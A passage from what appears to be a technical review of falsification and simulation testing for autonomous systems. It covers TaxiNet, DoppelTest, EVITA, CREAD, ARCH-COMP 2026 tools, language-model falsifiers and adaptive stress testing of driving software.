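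Repair also has to consider the whole system, since the fault may not lie in any single feature. Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) note in *Automated repair of feature interaction failures in automated driving systems* that several automatic methods could already fix bugs in individual programs, but researchers had done little work on failures caused by interactions between components.

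### An aircraft that loses the centreline

Boeing's TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

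Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the taxiing system with the X-Plane flight simulator and VerifAI, a toolkit that generates simulated tests and checks them against formal requirements. The aircraft could start each 30-second run up to 8 m from the centreline, so they relaxed the requirement to coming within 1.5 m of the line inside 10 seconds and then staying there. The tests varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, cloud type, rain, starting point along 2,000 m of runway, and starting angle, up to 30 degrees either way. Boeing's team didn't tell the Berkeley team which images it had used to train the network, so the Berkeley team couldn't aim tests at known gaps.

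Random sampling was enough to find the failures, but explaining them took more work. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of them it left the runway.

Fremont and colleagues plotted the results against each condition. The aircraft consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, often veering off completely. According to the airport map, another runway crosses there, and in the simulated images the crossing hid the painted lines.

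Clear afternoons were more puzzling, because the light was bright and the aircraft did well at noon, but it did badly later in the day. The team noticed in the images that the aircraft's own shadow came into view shortly after noon and moved across the picture during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they varied only the time of day under a clear sky, once with shadows and once with shadows switched off in the simulator. Without shadows, the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

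The failing tests were then repeated with the true position and angle from the simulator in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft passed every one, so all of these failures came from the network.

TaxiNet is therefore only a borderline case of Leveson's argument, since one component was plainly at fault. But the network had no specification to violate. A contract stating that its estimate is always within, say, half a metre of the truth would be easy to write but false. A usable contract would have to specify the images for which the estimate is accurate. Nobody knows how to express "the runway markings are visible" as a condition on pixels, and nobody knew that the aircraft's shadow mattered until the simulations showed it. A proof could show that the controller keeps the aircraft close to the line as long as the estimates are accurate enough, but the network's accuracy would remain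 unproven.

Testing the network on single images would also have revealed errors, but it would not have shown which ones matter. The aircraft can recover from one bad estimate if the next is good, but a shadow that stays in view can distort every estimate for many seconds.

The team then tried to fix the network by training it again on images from the simulator. Each new version used the same amount of training data as the original:

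| Version of the network | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on conditions spread evenly over the range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained with extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but not the problem at the crossing. The last version rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the line, and it did worse elsewhere than the other retrained versions.

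Adding known failures to the training data helped less than adding more random images. The team took the network trained on random conditions and trained it further with 20% more images. When the added images were random, 85% of runs met the requirement. The figure was 82% with images that a guided search had concentrated on failures, and 73% with images of the crossing alone, which was worse than before the extra training. Engineers can tell from a counterexample which SafeDrive rule to change, but they can't use one to repair a neural network as directly.

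After about 1,200 runs, the guided search was choosing starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 m along the runway about 79% of the time. A proof could use this result because a contract for the network could explicitly exclude that stretch. Compositional falsification attempts a similar combination of searches and contracts.

Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing didn't intend to deploy. They didn't attempt a proof of the whole system. The large failure rate came from random sampling, so the study also isn't evidence that guided search works better than random search.

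### Cars that meet copies of themselves

Tests of automated cars usually put one car among scripted vehicles that follow a fixed path or a simple rule. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, for example, Naziri and Stocco (2025) take a simulated drive without a collision and find the moments when the car nearly hit another vehicle. They replay those moments with a different model of vehicle or a different steering angle. This exposed more than twice as many failures as picking the moments at random.

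Collisions with scripted vehicles are hard to interpret. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (2023), Huai, Chen and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in random scripted traffic. In 240 hours they recorded 1,109 scenarios with collisions. They checked each one and found the scripted vehicle solely responsible every time. In 1,097 cases, it had driven into the back of the automated car.

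DoppelTest, a tool by Huai and colleagues, runs a copy of Apollo in every car. Each copy is programmed to follow the traffic rules and can react to the others. Huai and colleagues argue that if two copies collide, at least one must have made a mistake, so the collision reveals a bug.

DoppelTest's genetic algorithm varies the cars' routes and starting times, the pedestrians and the traffic lights. It favours scenarios in which road users come close together, cars make many different decisions, routes cross and many violations occur. It keeps scenarios that do well on different goals, because one that brings cars close together may involve few decisions. DoppelTest then checks each run for collisions, crossing on red, failing to stop at a stop sign, and failing to find a route.

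In 240 hours it produced 165 scenarios with violations. Huai and colleagues reviewed them by hand and excluded 42 in which a pedestrian, who was still scripted, had walked into a slow car that had the right of way. The other 123 fell into eight types:

| Behaviour of the automated car | Violations |
|---|---|
| Reacts too late when another road user changes direction | 41 |
| Rolls through a stop sign at about 0.2 m/s | 33 |
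| Doesn't plan a new path around a slowly moving obstacle | 19 |
| Predicts another road user's path wrongly | 12 |
| Collides while returning to its lane after overtaking | 9 |
| Stops on the line at a red light, then drives on | 5 |
| Passes in front of another vehicle at a junction instead of giving way | 2 |
| Finds no route although one exists | 2 |

Forty of the 123 concern stop signs, traffic lights or routes, and don't depend on how two cars react to each other. Ordinary contracts could have caught many of them. In the red-light case, Apollo looked for traffic lights only ahead of the car's front end, so if the car stopped on the stop line, Apollo no longer considered the light and turned left on red. A contract requiring that no part of the car cross the line on red would have ruled this out. Huai and colleagues submitted a fix for one of the eight types, and Apollo's developers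 accepted it.

The returning-to-lane collisions are closer to what Leveson describes. In one, a car has stopped in its lane, and a second car starts to overtake it in the oncoming lane. The second car sees a third car approaching and gives way by stopping on the yellow line in the middle of the road. This blocks the third car's lane, so the third car tries to go around and also stops on the yellow line. The second car sees that the third has stopped and resumes overtaking. By then the first car has started moving, at 10 m/s, and the second car hits it when pulling back into the lane.

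A contract for overtaking would probably have assumed that the car being overtaken stays where it is, and a test with a parked, scripted car would have confirmed it. The assumption is false when that car is running the same software. Requiring the overtaking car to check the lane again before returning to it would have prevented this collision, but someone would first have had to think of a stopped car that moves off halfway through the manoeuvre.

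DoppelTest gives each car the exact positions of the others, so Apollo never has to recognise anything in an image. Recognition failures like TaxiNet's therefore can't occur in these tests. All the cars also run Apollo, so the tests can't reveal conflicts between software from different makers.

### Searching for interactions instead of collisions

The tool EVITA takes the idea of testing copies further. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated car that avoids a scripted vehicle. When a second automated car replaces the scripted vehicle, with all starting points and destinations unchanged, the two cars collide.

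Component-by-component proofs can miss failures that arise when each car relies on a prediction of the other. Suppose two cars on a motorway, one in the left lane and one in the right, both want the empty middle lane. Each moves over if it predicts the lane will stay free, and each assumes the other will keep to its own lane. A scripted car that never changes lane can't trigger this failure, but a copy of the same car can, because it moves over at the same moment.

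The contract here is "I won't hit anyone, as long as the others do what I predict". A proof that treats the other car as part of the environment takes that assumption as given, even though it is false. A proof that includes the other car as a component has to show that the other car's promise supports the assumption. This proof fails, because "I won't hit anyone" doesn't imply "I'll do what you predict". Contracts can therefore expose the problem, but only if engineers include both cars in the proof. A richer contract might require every car to announce a lane change before starting it, but that would help only among cars that follow the contract, which excludes cars driven by people.

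EVITA searches directly for cars that influence each other. It records an interaction when a car has replanned its path since the last time step and something in the scene, such as another car, a traffic light or a road sign, probably caused the change. Both conditions are easy to check in Apollo, because its planning module attaches a reason to each new path. EVITA was also tried on FrenetiX, an open-source path planner for cars that calculates a new path at every step, even when it doesn't need one. For FrenetiX, EVITA adds up the distances between the old and new paths at the same future moments, and treats the car as having replanned if the total exceeds a set threshold. For example, if the paths differ by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 m at three moments, the total is 1.6 m. EVITA then looks for another vehicle nearby. That vehicle may not be the cause, so some recorded interactions are false, though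 Cavaleri and colleagues found in a sample that these had little effect.

To tell interactions apart, EVITA compares the old and new paths at the last future moment they both cover. It measures how far the new position is from the old one, forwards or backwards and left or right, and plots this change on a grid called an interaction map. The centre of the grid represents no change, and cells further out represent larger changes. A car that brakes for another fills cells on the backwards side, and one that swerves left fills cells on the left. The number of filled cells shows how many kinds of interaction a set of tests has covered.

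The search tries to maximise the number of interactions in a scenario, make the scenario different from earlier ones, and use as few cars as possible so that engineers can understand what happened. It measures difference by counting the interactions of each type (forwards, left, backwards-right and so on) and finding the distance to the most similar earlier scenario. If that earlier scenario had three left swerves and one braking, a new one with three left swerves and five brakings would score 4. This measure is flawed because it also counts a scenario with six left swerves as different from one with three, although it contains nothing new.

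None of these goals is defined in terms of collisions, but DoppelTest rewards violations directly. Cavaleri and colleagues argue that rewarding violations tends to turn up the same problem repeatedly, and that searching for varied interactions should expose more kinds of failure.

In a comparison of EVITA and DoppelTest, each tool ran ten times on each road layout. On FrenetiX, with five highway and suburban layouts and three hours per run, EVITA found more interactions and more distinct types of collision on every layout, and more total collisions on all but one. On Apollo, with one street block in Sunnyvale, California, the tools produced similar numbers of interactions, but EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 distinct types, while DoppelTest found 30 of 4 types. EVITA's scenarios also generally had fewer cars.

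Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The Apollo results don't support this, because EVITA's collisions there were more varied than DoppelTest's even though its interactions were slightly less varied. Something else about the search must explain the difference.

EVITA counts two collisions as distinct if they differ in point of impact, relative speed or angle. This definition allows 968 types of collision, and a single bug could produce several of them. EVITA's 14 distinct collisions therefore can't be compared with DoppelTest's eight types of bug, which people identified by hand.

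Both tools use copies of the same software, so comparing them shows which search is better at finding failures among copies. It doesn't show how many of those failures a test with scripted traffic, or a proof, would have missed. DoppelTest's random baseline, in which none of the 1,109 collisions revealed a bug, is better evidence about scripted traffic. But a guided search with more sensible scripted vehicles might have done better.

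### Test programs that share results

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) presents CREAD, which divides the search among three cooperating programs called agents. These agents are part of the testing tool, not cars on the road.

A fuzzer uses a large language model to design traffic scenarios and choose a disturbance such as fog, rain or darkness. The simulator runs each scenario with and without the disturbance. A validator compares the two runs and reports a problem if the disturbance made the car's behaviour disproportionately worse. The fuzzer and validator write their results to a shared store, which an orchestrator uses to decide which scenarios to vary next.

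The simulator has no cameras, so Gu and colleagues represent bad weather by adding errors to the car's data on its lane, speed and position. The driving program is a simple set of fixed rules. Paired runs, with and without the errors, help to find the cause of a failure. If the car crashes only when the errors are present, the crash came from the way the driving program handled wrong information.

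They compared the full system with two simpler versions, for 50 rounds each in two settings. One version had the fuzzer and the validator but no shared store or orchestrator, and the other had only the fuzzer:

| Version | Highway: failures per 100 scenarios | Highway: collision rate | Roundabout: failures per 100 scenarios | Roundabout: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer only | 12 | 0.8% | 38 | 6.8% |
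| Fuzzer and validator, not cooperating | 14 | 2.0% | 58 | 11.5% |
| Cooperating programs | 52 | 13.0% | 52 | 15.7% |

Cooperation made a large difference on the highway. On the roundabout, the version without cooperation found slightly more failures. With 50 rounds each, though, a gap between 58 and 52 could easily be chance. The cooperating version still had the highest collision rate in both settings.

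It isn't clear what Gu and colleagues counted as failures. They describe the 52 on the highway as scenarios that cause collisions, but they report a collision rate of 13%, and their list of failure types also includes near misses, lane departures, speeding and perception faults. If the 52 include near misses, they are weaker evidence of danger than 52 crashes would be.

A richer contract could probably have caught many of these failures, because both components are simple. The failures come from the driving rules' false assumption that the car knows where it is and how fast other vehicles are going, which is easy to state in this simulator. An engineer could work out how large an error the rules tolerate, write that limit into the contract, and compare it with the errors that the fuzzer may add. In a real car, though, the errors would come from a perception system with the same difficulty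 as TaxiNet's.

Gu and colleagues compared CREAD only with reduced versions of itself. They describe it as work in progress and warn against treating its failures as realistic failures of a deployed car.

### Searches also need a model and a requirement

Defenders of contracts can reply that a search depends on much the same things as a proof. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes the toolkit later used on TaxiNet as centred on "simulation guided by formal models and specifications". Somebody has to build the simulated world, choose what varies in it and state what counts as failure. If any of these leaves something out, the search will miss it too.

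A search can find only failures that its simulated tests can produce. The TaxiNet tests exposed the problem with shadows because the simulator draws them, and the problem vanished when the team switched them off. The tests exposed the problem at the runway crossing because the simulated airport had one and the starting points went far enough down the runway to reach it. DoppelTest can't find errors in recognising other cars, and EVITA's tests contain no pedestrians.

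None of these studies ran a compositional proof on the same system and showed that it passed, so the claim that proofs miss these failures rests on reasoning about what the contracts would have contained. The ACAS X work did apply both methods to one system, and each method found problems that the other's model couldn't represent.

Even so, a search can expose a false assumption that nobody thought of, as it did for the invented car. A simulator built for general use can contain relevant details that nobody singled out. X-Plane draws shadows to make the scenery look right, and the engineers didn't learn that shadows mattered until the aircraft had failed.

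Searches also handle components without a usable contract better than proofs do, since a search only has to run them. A search can work with a single requirement for the whole system, such as "no collisions", while a compositional proof also needs a suitable guarantee from every component its argument relies on. In SafeDrive, the integration component was the one without such a guarantee.

Engineers can write contracts before a simulator exists, and writing them requires the people responsible for each component to say what they expect from the others. For SafeDrive, asking which command should take priority in each conflict might have uncovered several of the faults without simulation. Leveson's hazard analysis works partly in this way, by making engineers ask when a correct-looking command would be dangerous.

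Neither method helps much when a system-level requirement is missing. The TaxiNet requirement concerned only the distance from the centreline, so an aircraft that followed the line perfectly across an occupied runway would have passed every test. A proof of the same requirement would not have ruled out this behaviour either. But a search leaves a recording, in which an engineer may notice the other aircraft.

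## Does guided search beat random sampling?

Guided search clearly beats random sampling when failures take up a tiny part of the input space. When failures are common, random sampling finds them about as quickly, and some guided tools do worse. TaxiNet was an easy case because random tests alone exposed its failures. The broadest comparison comes from ARCH-COMP, the yearly falsification competition, which publishes results for uniform random sampling alongside those of the guided tools.

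### The 2026 competition

Eight tools entered the 2026 competition: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo. Each team ran its own tool on its own computers, ten times per requirement, with a limit of 1,500 simulations per run. The benchmarks include the automatic transmission (requirements beginning with AT), the line of five cars (CC), a pacemaker, a steam condenser and an F-16 that must not hit the ground. Teams chose the form of their input signals in one half of the competition, and the organisers fixed it in the other.

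The teams then submitted the inputs they had found. Tanmay Khandait, the report's lead author, checked that each input stayed within its permitted range and violated the requirement. Khandait also belongs to the Ψ-TaLiRo team, but the data and instructions are public, so anyone can repeat the check. The check is incomplete, since the software doesn't yet cover the F-16, for example.

For each tool, Khandait and colleagues report the number of successful trials and the mean number of simulations in those trials. The mean excludes failed trials, so a tool that succeeds only once, after few simulations, can look efficient. They don't compare running times.

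### Easy and hard requirements

AT2 requires the engine to stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for 10 seconds. Random sampling found a violation in all ten trials, after 7.6 runs on average. This suggests that about one random input in eight violates the requirement, so guided search has little room to improve on random sampling here.

CC4 is much harder. From any moment in the first 65 seconds, the gap between the last two cars must reach at least 8 within 30 seconds and stay there for 5 seconds. To violate this, a search has to find a period of about 35 seconds in which the gap never stays at 8 or more for 5 seconds straight, while controlling only the first car in the line. Random sampling never found a violation. It also failed on AT1, a speed limit that can be broken only at near-full throttle.

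The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the mean number of runs in brackets.

| Tool | AT2 | AT1 | CC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (7.6) | 0 | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | 10 (17.2) | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA | 10 (179.2) | 0 | 2 (618) |
| CRLFal, fixed input format | 10 (20.7) | 10 (30.7) | 8 (43.6) |
| FalCAuN | 10 (128) | 10 (448) | 10 (474) |
| FlexiFal, fixed input format | 10 (64) | no result | no result |
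| ForeSee | 7 (52.4) | 8 (472.6) | 8 (522.8) |
| GLLMPro, fixed input format | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | no result |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (9.7) | 0 | 0 |

In the fixed format, random sampling needed 18.8 runs on AT2 and again found nothing on AT1 or CC4. FalCAuN's figures are less certain than the others, because the checker did not confirm its CC4 results and the report gives no confirmed count for AT1 or AT2.

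Ψ-TaLiRo's result on AT2 is close to random sampling because its optimiser samples 100 points before its statistical model starts to guide the search. Its average of 9.7 runs comes from that unguided stage. Ψ-TaLiRo also had to share 1,500 runs among all ten gearbox requirements, which may partly explain its failure on AT1. Part-X, another algorithm from the same toolbox, found a violation of AT1 in every trial after about 35 runs.

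In the organisers' results for 18 requirements in the free format, random sampling succeeded in all ten trials on 12, in some trials on four, and in none on the other two, AT1 and CC4.

Guided search did worse than random sampling on some of the 12. On AT6b, which combines engine speed and vehicle speed, random sampling found a violation in every trial, after 251 runs on average. ARIsTEO and FalCAuN never found one. ATheNA succeeded in eight trials, and Ψ-TaLiRo in nine, after 545 runs on average. ForeSee, which its developers built for requirements that mix signals of different sizes, needed 252 runs, almost the same as random sampling. Only CRLFal was clearly faster, with an average of 53 runs.

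The form of the input can matter more than the algorithm. For AT51, the earlier requirement about staying in first gear, random sampling with the free input format found a violation in one of ten trials, after 923 runs. With the fixed format, it found a violation in all ten trials, after 20.5 runs on average.

Uniform sampling is also a weak version of random search. Suppose a sampler instead set each control point of AT1 to its lowest or highest value by coin toss. With the control points described earlier (seven for throttle, three for brake), the vehicle breaks the limit if the first four throttle settings are high and the first two brake settings are zero, which happens in one draw out of 64 on average. Without any guidance, this sampler would almost always find a violation within 1,500 runs, and it would be a fairer baseline for the guided tools.

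FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, is the best case for guidance. It approximates the system with a linear model in transformed variables, computes what that model can reach, and solves for the input that should bring the run closest to a violation. In *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), FReaK succeeded in all ten trials on each of the 21 free-format requirements it attempted, needing an average of 4.8 runs for AT1 and 176.7 for CC4. It also found a violation of the steam condenser's requirement, which no tool did in 2026. Random sampling was faster than FReaK on only one of the 17 requirements that both attempted, CC5.

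Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner for 2026. The tools work in very different ways, several teams covered only some of the requirements, and no tool was best throughout.

### Guidance that people add

The teams supplied some of the guidance behind these results, as with ATheNA's hand-written scores. For AT51, the score steers the first three throttle settings towards 35%, 0% and 50%. Under the competition's rules, configurations should not add knowledge about the solution, but the organisers use common sense in applying this rule.

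These hints helped less than one might expect. On AT1, the score guides the search toward the right area, but ATheNA still found no counterexample in any of its ten trials of 1,500 runs each.

Other choices are harder to notice. FlexiFal's training set size was chosen by trial and error, aiming for the smallest that still led to success, and its totals leave out the simulations used in those trials. FalCAuN allows only three throttle settings (0, 50 and 100) and two brake settings (0 and 325), which can change at most every two seconds, so its inputs already include the extreme ones needed for AT1.

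FalCAuN also reuses information from one requirement when it tests the next. It builds a finite-state model from past runs and uses a model checker to look for a violation in that model (Waga, 2020, *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*). If the real system doesn't reproduce the violation, FalCAuN corrects the model and tries again. In Waga's experiments, using robustness to guide the search for errors in the learned model falsified more requirements on average than searching for those errors at random.

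### A falsifier that learns step by step

CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to choose the input piece by piece. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* had already divided the input into segments, but CRLFal bases each choice on what the system is doing at that step. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described the basic loop. At each time step, the learning program picks the next input value, the simulator extends the run, and the program receives the new state and a reward. If the finished run violates the requirement, the search stops. Otherwise, another run begins, and the program keeps what it has learned.

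The difficulty is choosing a reward for each step. With the speed limit of 120, suppose the vehicle reaches 110 after eight seconds and then slows down. The robustness of the run so far stays at 10 whether the vehicle is now travelling at 100 or 40. The program can't learn from a reward based on that number that 100 is the better position.

CRLFal therefore replaces robustness with a measure of how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation. It trains one neural network to propose the next input from the current output, and a second to estimate how much reward will follow.

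With a budget of 100 simulations per trial, CRLFal succeeded in all ten trials on 15 of the 16 gearbox and car-following requirements, and in eight of ten on the remaining one, CC4. The average number of simulations it needed ranged from 4 to 53 across the requirements. Random sampling in the same fixed format was faster on AT2, AT51 and AT53.

CRLFal had the strongest results among the tools that published results in 2026 for both AT1 and CC4. But its team has reported no competition results for the pacemaker or the neural-network controller of a levitating magnet, and the gearbox and car-following models are old and well known to people who build these tools.

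### Language models as falsifiers

Two newer tools ask a large language model for the next input. GLLMPro sends OpenAI's GPT-5 the requirement, a description of the inputs and the robustness of earlier runs, and GPT-5 replies with up to eight candidates at a time. GLLMPro discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tried, and simulates the rest. Discarded candidates don't count towards the 1,500.

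GLLMPro found violations of AT1 and AT2 on the first run in all ten trials. On the pacemaker it needed 4.8 runs on average, while random sampling needed 576 and succeeded in only six trials. GLLMPro did worse than random sampling on AT54, a requirement about fourth gear, where it needed 161 runs and random sampling needed 48. It also did worse on CC5, where it succeeded in seven trials after 251 runs on average, while random sampling succeeded in all ten after 37.

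LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built on Ψ-TaLiRo, asks for one candidate at a time and uses a more detailed prompt, which lists the signal names, the requirement, and the last ten runs with their output values and critical times. They ran it with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, limited it to 100 simulations, and compared it with the best tool on each requirement in the 2025 competition, which was nearly always FReaK.

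LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties, when methods were ranked by successful trials and then by mean number of runs. On six of those 14, it found a counterexample on the first run in every trial. Some of its other leads are narrow. On AT6b, for example, it averaged 4.7 runs and FReaK averaged 6.2, and with ten trials such gaps could be due to chance.

The guided search never succeeded on AT51, AT54, the steam condenser or one version of the magnet controller. On the ordinary magnet requirement it succeeded in one of ten trials, while random sampling succeeded in all of them after about 39 runs. AT51 and AT54 depend on the gear, so their score has plateaus that give the model little to learn from.

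Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison with random sampling is partly wrong. They report that random sampling had no successes on the F-16, the steam condenser and two versions of the magnet controller, but according to Khandait and colleagues' 2025 report, nobody ran it on those four systems in the free format. Two of the six first-run successes were on those four systems.

### Does the model know about cars, or about the benchmark?

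A numerical optimiser has no data to guide its search before the first run, but a language model can guess from the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" that full throttle and no braking will make a vehicle go fast. For AT1, the openly available model gpt-oss-20b produced this reasoning: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, to test how much the search depends on having the signal names and the requirement in the prompt. When the prompt only numbered the inputs, the search found a violation of AT1 in nine of ten trials, after 25.2 runs on average. When the prompt included the names and the requirement, it found one in all ten, after 1.4 runs on average. On CC3, adding them cut the average from 14.7 runs to 1.0.

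The experiment added the names and the requirement to the prompt together, so it doesn't show which of the two helped. The extra information could also mislead. On requirement CC5, the plain prompt succeeded in every trial, after 12 runs on average, while the prompt with names and the requirement succeeded in five trials, after 59 runs on average. GLLMPro, which also supplies names, did badly on CC5 too.

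Some first-run successes don't depend on knowing what the inputs mean. gpt-5-nano falsified the magnet requirement NNx on the first run in all ten trials, even when it was given only numbered inputs. A default guess, such as the same value throughout, is probably enough to falsify that requirement.

These benchmarks may also have been in the models' training data. The gearbox requirements date from 2015, the competition has published reports since 2017, and its public repository holds validation data. The reports even describe ATheNA's hand-written hints. A model trained on this material could appear to understand gearboxes when it was only recalling what it had seen.

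LLM-Falsifier's results seem to come more from general knowledge than from detailed recall of the benchmark. Anyone who has driven a car could suggest the answer to AT1. The published hint for AT51 gives throttle settings, but LLM-Falsifier still failed in all ten trials. This evidence is indirect, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't discuss memorisation among the limitations of their method.

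*ALIAS* (2026) tests whether a language model has memorised public exercises in TLA+, a language for specifying software, by changing the names in them and comparing the model's accuracy on the original and renamed versions. Renaming would suit a falsification benchmark less well, because changing "throttle" to "input 1" would keep the model from using its knowledge of cars as well as any memory of the benchmark. A better test would keep the plain names but use a new simulated vehicle, with different gear ratios and limits, that no language model could have seen. If LLM-Falsifier still succeeded on its first run, memory of the benchmark would not explain the result.

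### Driving tests

In automated driving, the evidence that learned tests beat random ones is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment in which reinforcement learning combined with many-objective search had outperformed random test generation. The replication kept the original settings but removed a confounding factor in how the experiment measured collisions, and reinforcement learning then did no better than random generation.

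They suspected two design faults. Parts of the reward gave the learning program contradictory feedback, and the algorithm, Q-learning, required them to divide continuous quantities such as distance into a few coarse bins. After they changed both, the new version did beat random generation.

The original claim failed, but a corrected version of the method succeeded. Random generation worked without any of this redesign, and a team that adopts reinforcement learning without running a random baseline wouldn't notice that its reward was faulty.

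Two of the studies described earlier also had random baselines. Tree search beat random sampling on ACAS X, and random scripted traffic around Apollo produced many collisions but revealed no bugs. The comparison of EVITA with DoppelTest doesn't test guided search against random sampling, because both tools are guided.

Newer work continues to add guidance. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) extends partial simulations with methods from robot motion planning, which grow a tree of possible paths by random sampling. It reports better results than alternative approaches on a simulated car with a neural-network controller. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues) proposes reinforcement learning to find manoeuvres that make other vehicles crash.

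### When guidance pays

If a share *p* of random inputs violates the requirement, random sampling needs 1/*p* runs on average to find a violation. That is 8 runs if the share is one in eight, and 10,000 if it is one in ten thousand. Guided search is faster if it saves more time by needing fewer runs than it spends choosing them.

On AT6a, LLM-Falsifier needed 3.3 runs on average and random sampling needed 74.4. But gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds per step on the gearbox benchmark, so the whole search took about four and a half minutes. Random sampling would finish sooner if each simulation took less than about four seconds. If each took a minute, random sampling would need about 74 minutes and LLM-Falsifier about eight. Waga notes that simulators of self-driving cars typically run at close to real time, which is slow enough for guidance to save time.

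Even with a slow simulator, guided search beats random sampling only if the score falls as a run gets closer to failure, as it does on AT1 but not on AT51, or if the search uses other knowledge of the system, such as what a throttle does.

Engineers rarely know *p* in advance, so it makes sense to start with random runs, perhaps a hundred. If several fail, engineers don't need guided search to find a first counterexample, and the share that failed is an unbiased estimate of *p*, which a guided search can't provide without corrections. If none fail, the hundred runs have used little compute compared with the search that follows.

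## Do failures found in a simulator happen outside it?

Some failures found in a simulator also happen outside it. When engineers repeated two failing simulator tests on a test track, the real car behaved unsafely in five of eight runs. But a search can also return failures that don't help engineers, because the system may have had no way to avoid the crash, its surroundings may rarely behave that way, or the simulator may be wrong.

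### Crashes the car could not avoid

Adaptive stress testing gives every failure the same bonus, whoever caused it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated one car following another towards a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side. A run failed if a pedestrian or the rear car came within half a metre of the lead car. The researchers had the search find 25 failures, and in all of them the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

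A search that ranks runs by likelihood keeps returning small variations on the most likely failure, because these are usually more likely than a failure of a different kind.

Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. One accounts for fault using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules that defines a minimum safe distance and specifies how a car must respond once it is closer than that. With their settings, a car at 25 miles per hour must brake at 0.7 times gravity or harder once a pedestrian in its path is less than 9.1 m away. The program calculates the share of time steps in which the car breaks the rules, and a collision counts as a failure only if that share is above a threshold. The share also replaces the miss distance in the penalty for other runs. The printed formula penalises a run more when the car drove worse, which is the reverse of what their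 explanation implies, so the sign is probably a misprint.

They tested this with one car and one pedestrian, drawing 1,000 runs from a network trained on each reward. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new reward, the car broke the rules in every collision, but this is true by definition because other collisions no longer count. In most of the collisions, the car broke the rules for more than a quarter of the time steps, which is better evidence that the search had moved to more useful failures. In one collision under the new reward, sensor errors kept the car from stopping at all for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

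The result depends on how the engineer sets the rules. Corso and colleagues assumed that the car responds instantly, because their simulated car does. By their formula, a response time of half a second would extend the safe distance from 9.1 to 15.7 m. The rules also judge the car only after a situation has become dangerous, so a car that approaches a crosswalk too fast and then brakes as hard as the rules require is not at fault.

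The other change rewards variety. A failure earns more the further its paths lie from those of failures already found. To compare two paths, the program cuts each into the same number of segments, averages the positions in each segment, and takes the mean distance between matching averages. They ran this version on the two-car scenario for the same number of iterations:

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for variety |
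|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now point to possible weaknesses in the driving program. The other 15 remain because the variety bonus doesn't take fault into account, and Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes for later work. Because the search now rewards variety as well as likelihood, it no longer returns the 25 most likely failures.

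### Failures that depend on the disturbance model

A failure the car could have avoided may still be too improbable to matter. Adaptive stress testing estimates how probable a failure is from a disturbance model, which is chosen by whoever sets up the search. In the crosswalk tests, Corso and colleagues let each component of a pedestrian's acceleration range from −1 to 1 and each sensor error from 0 to 1, but they don't say where these ranges come from. Because the errors were never negative, the search could only make a measured position or speed too large, so it could not find failures that depend on an underestimate.

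A wrong model can also reverse the ranking of failures. In an invented example, two runs both end in a collision. In the first, the pedestrian accelerates unexpectedly by 2 m/s² for one step. In the second, the car misjudges her position by 1.5 m for one step. The engineer's model gives these disturbances normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 m/s² and 0.5 m. The acceleration is then two standard deviations from the mean and the sensor error three, which makes the first run about 12 times as likely as the second. But if the sensor's true standard deviation is 1 m, its error is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the second run is 2.4 times as likely as the first, so an engineer who relied on the model would have started by fixing the wrong problem.

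The mistake compounds over time. Suppose a collision requires a position error of 1 m for ten steps in a row. Under the engineer's model, this run is about 500 million times less likely than a run without errors, but under the correct model it is only about 150 times less likely.

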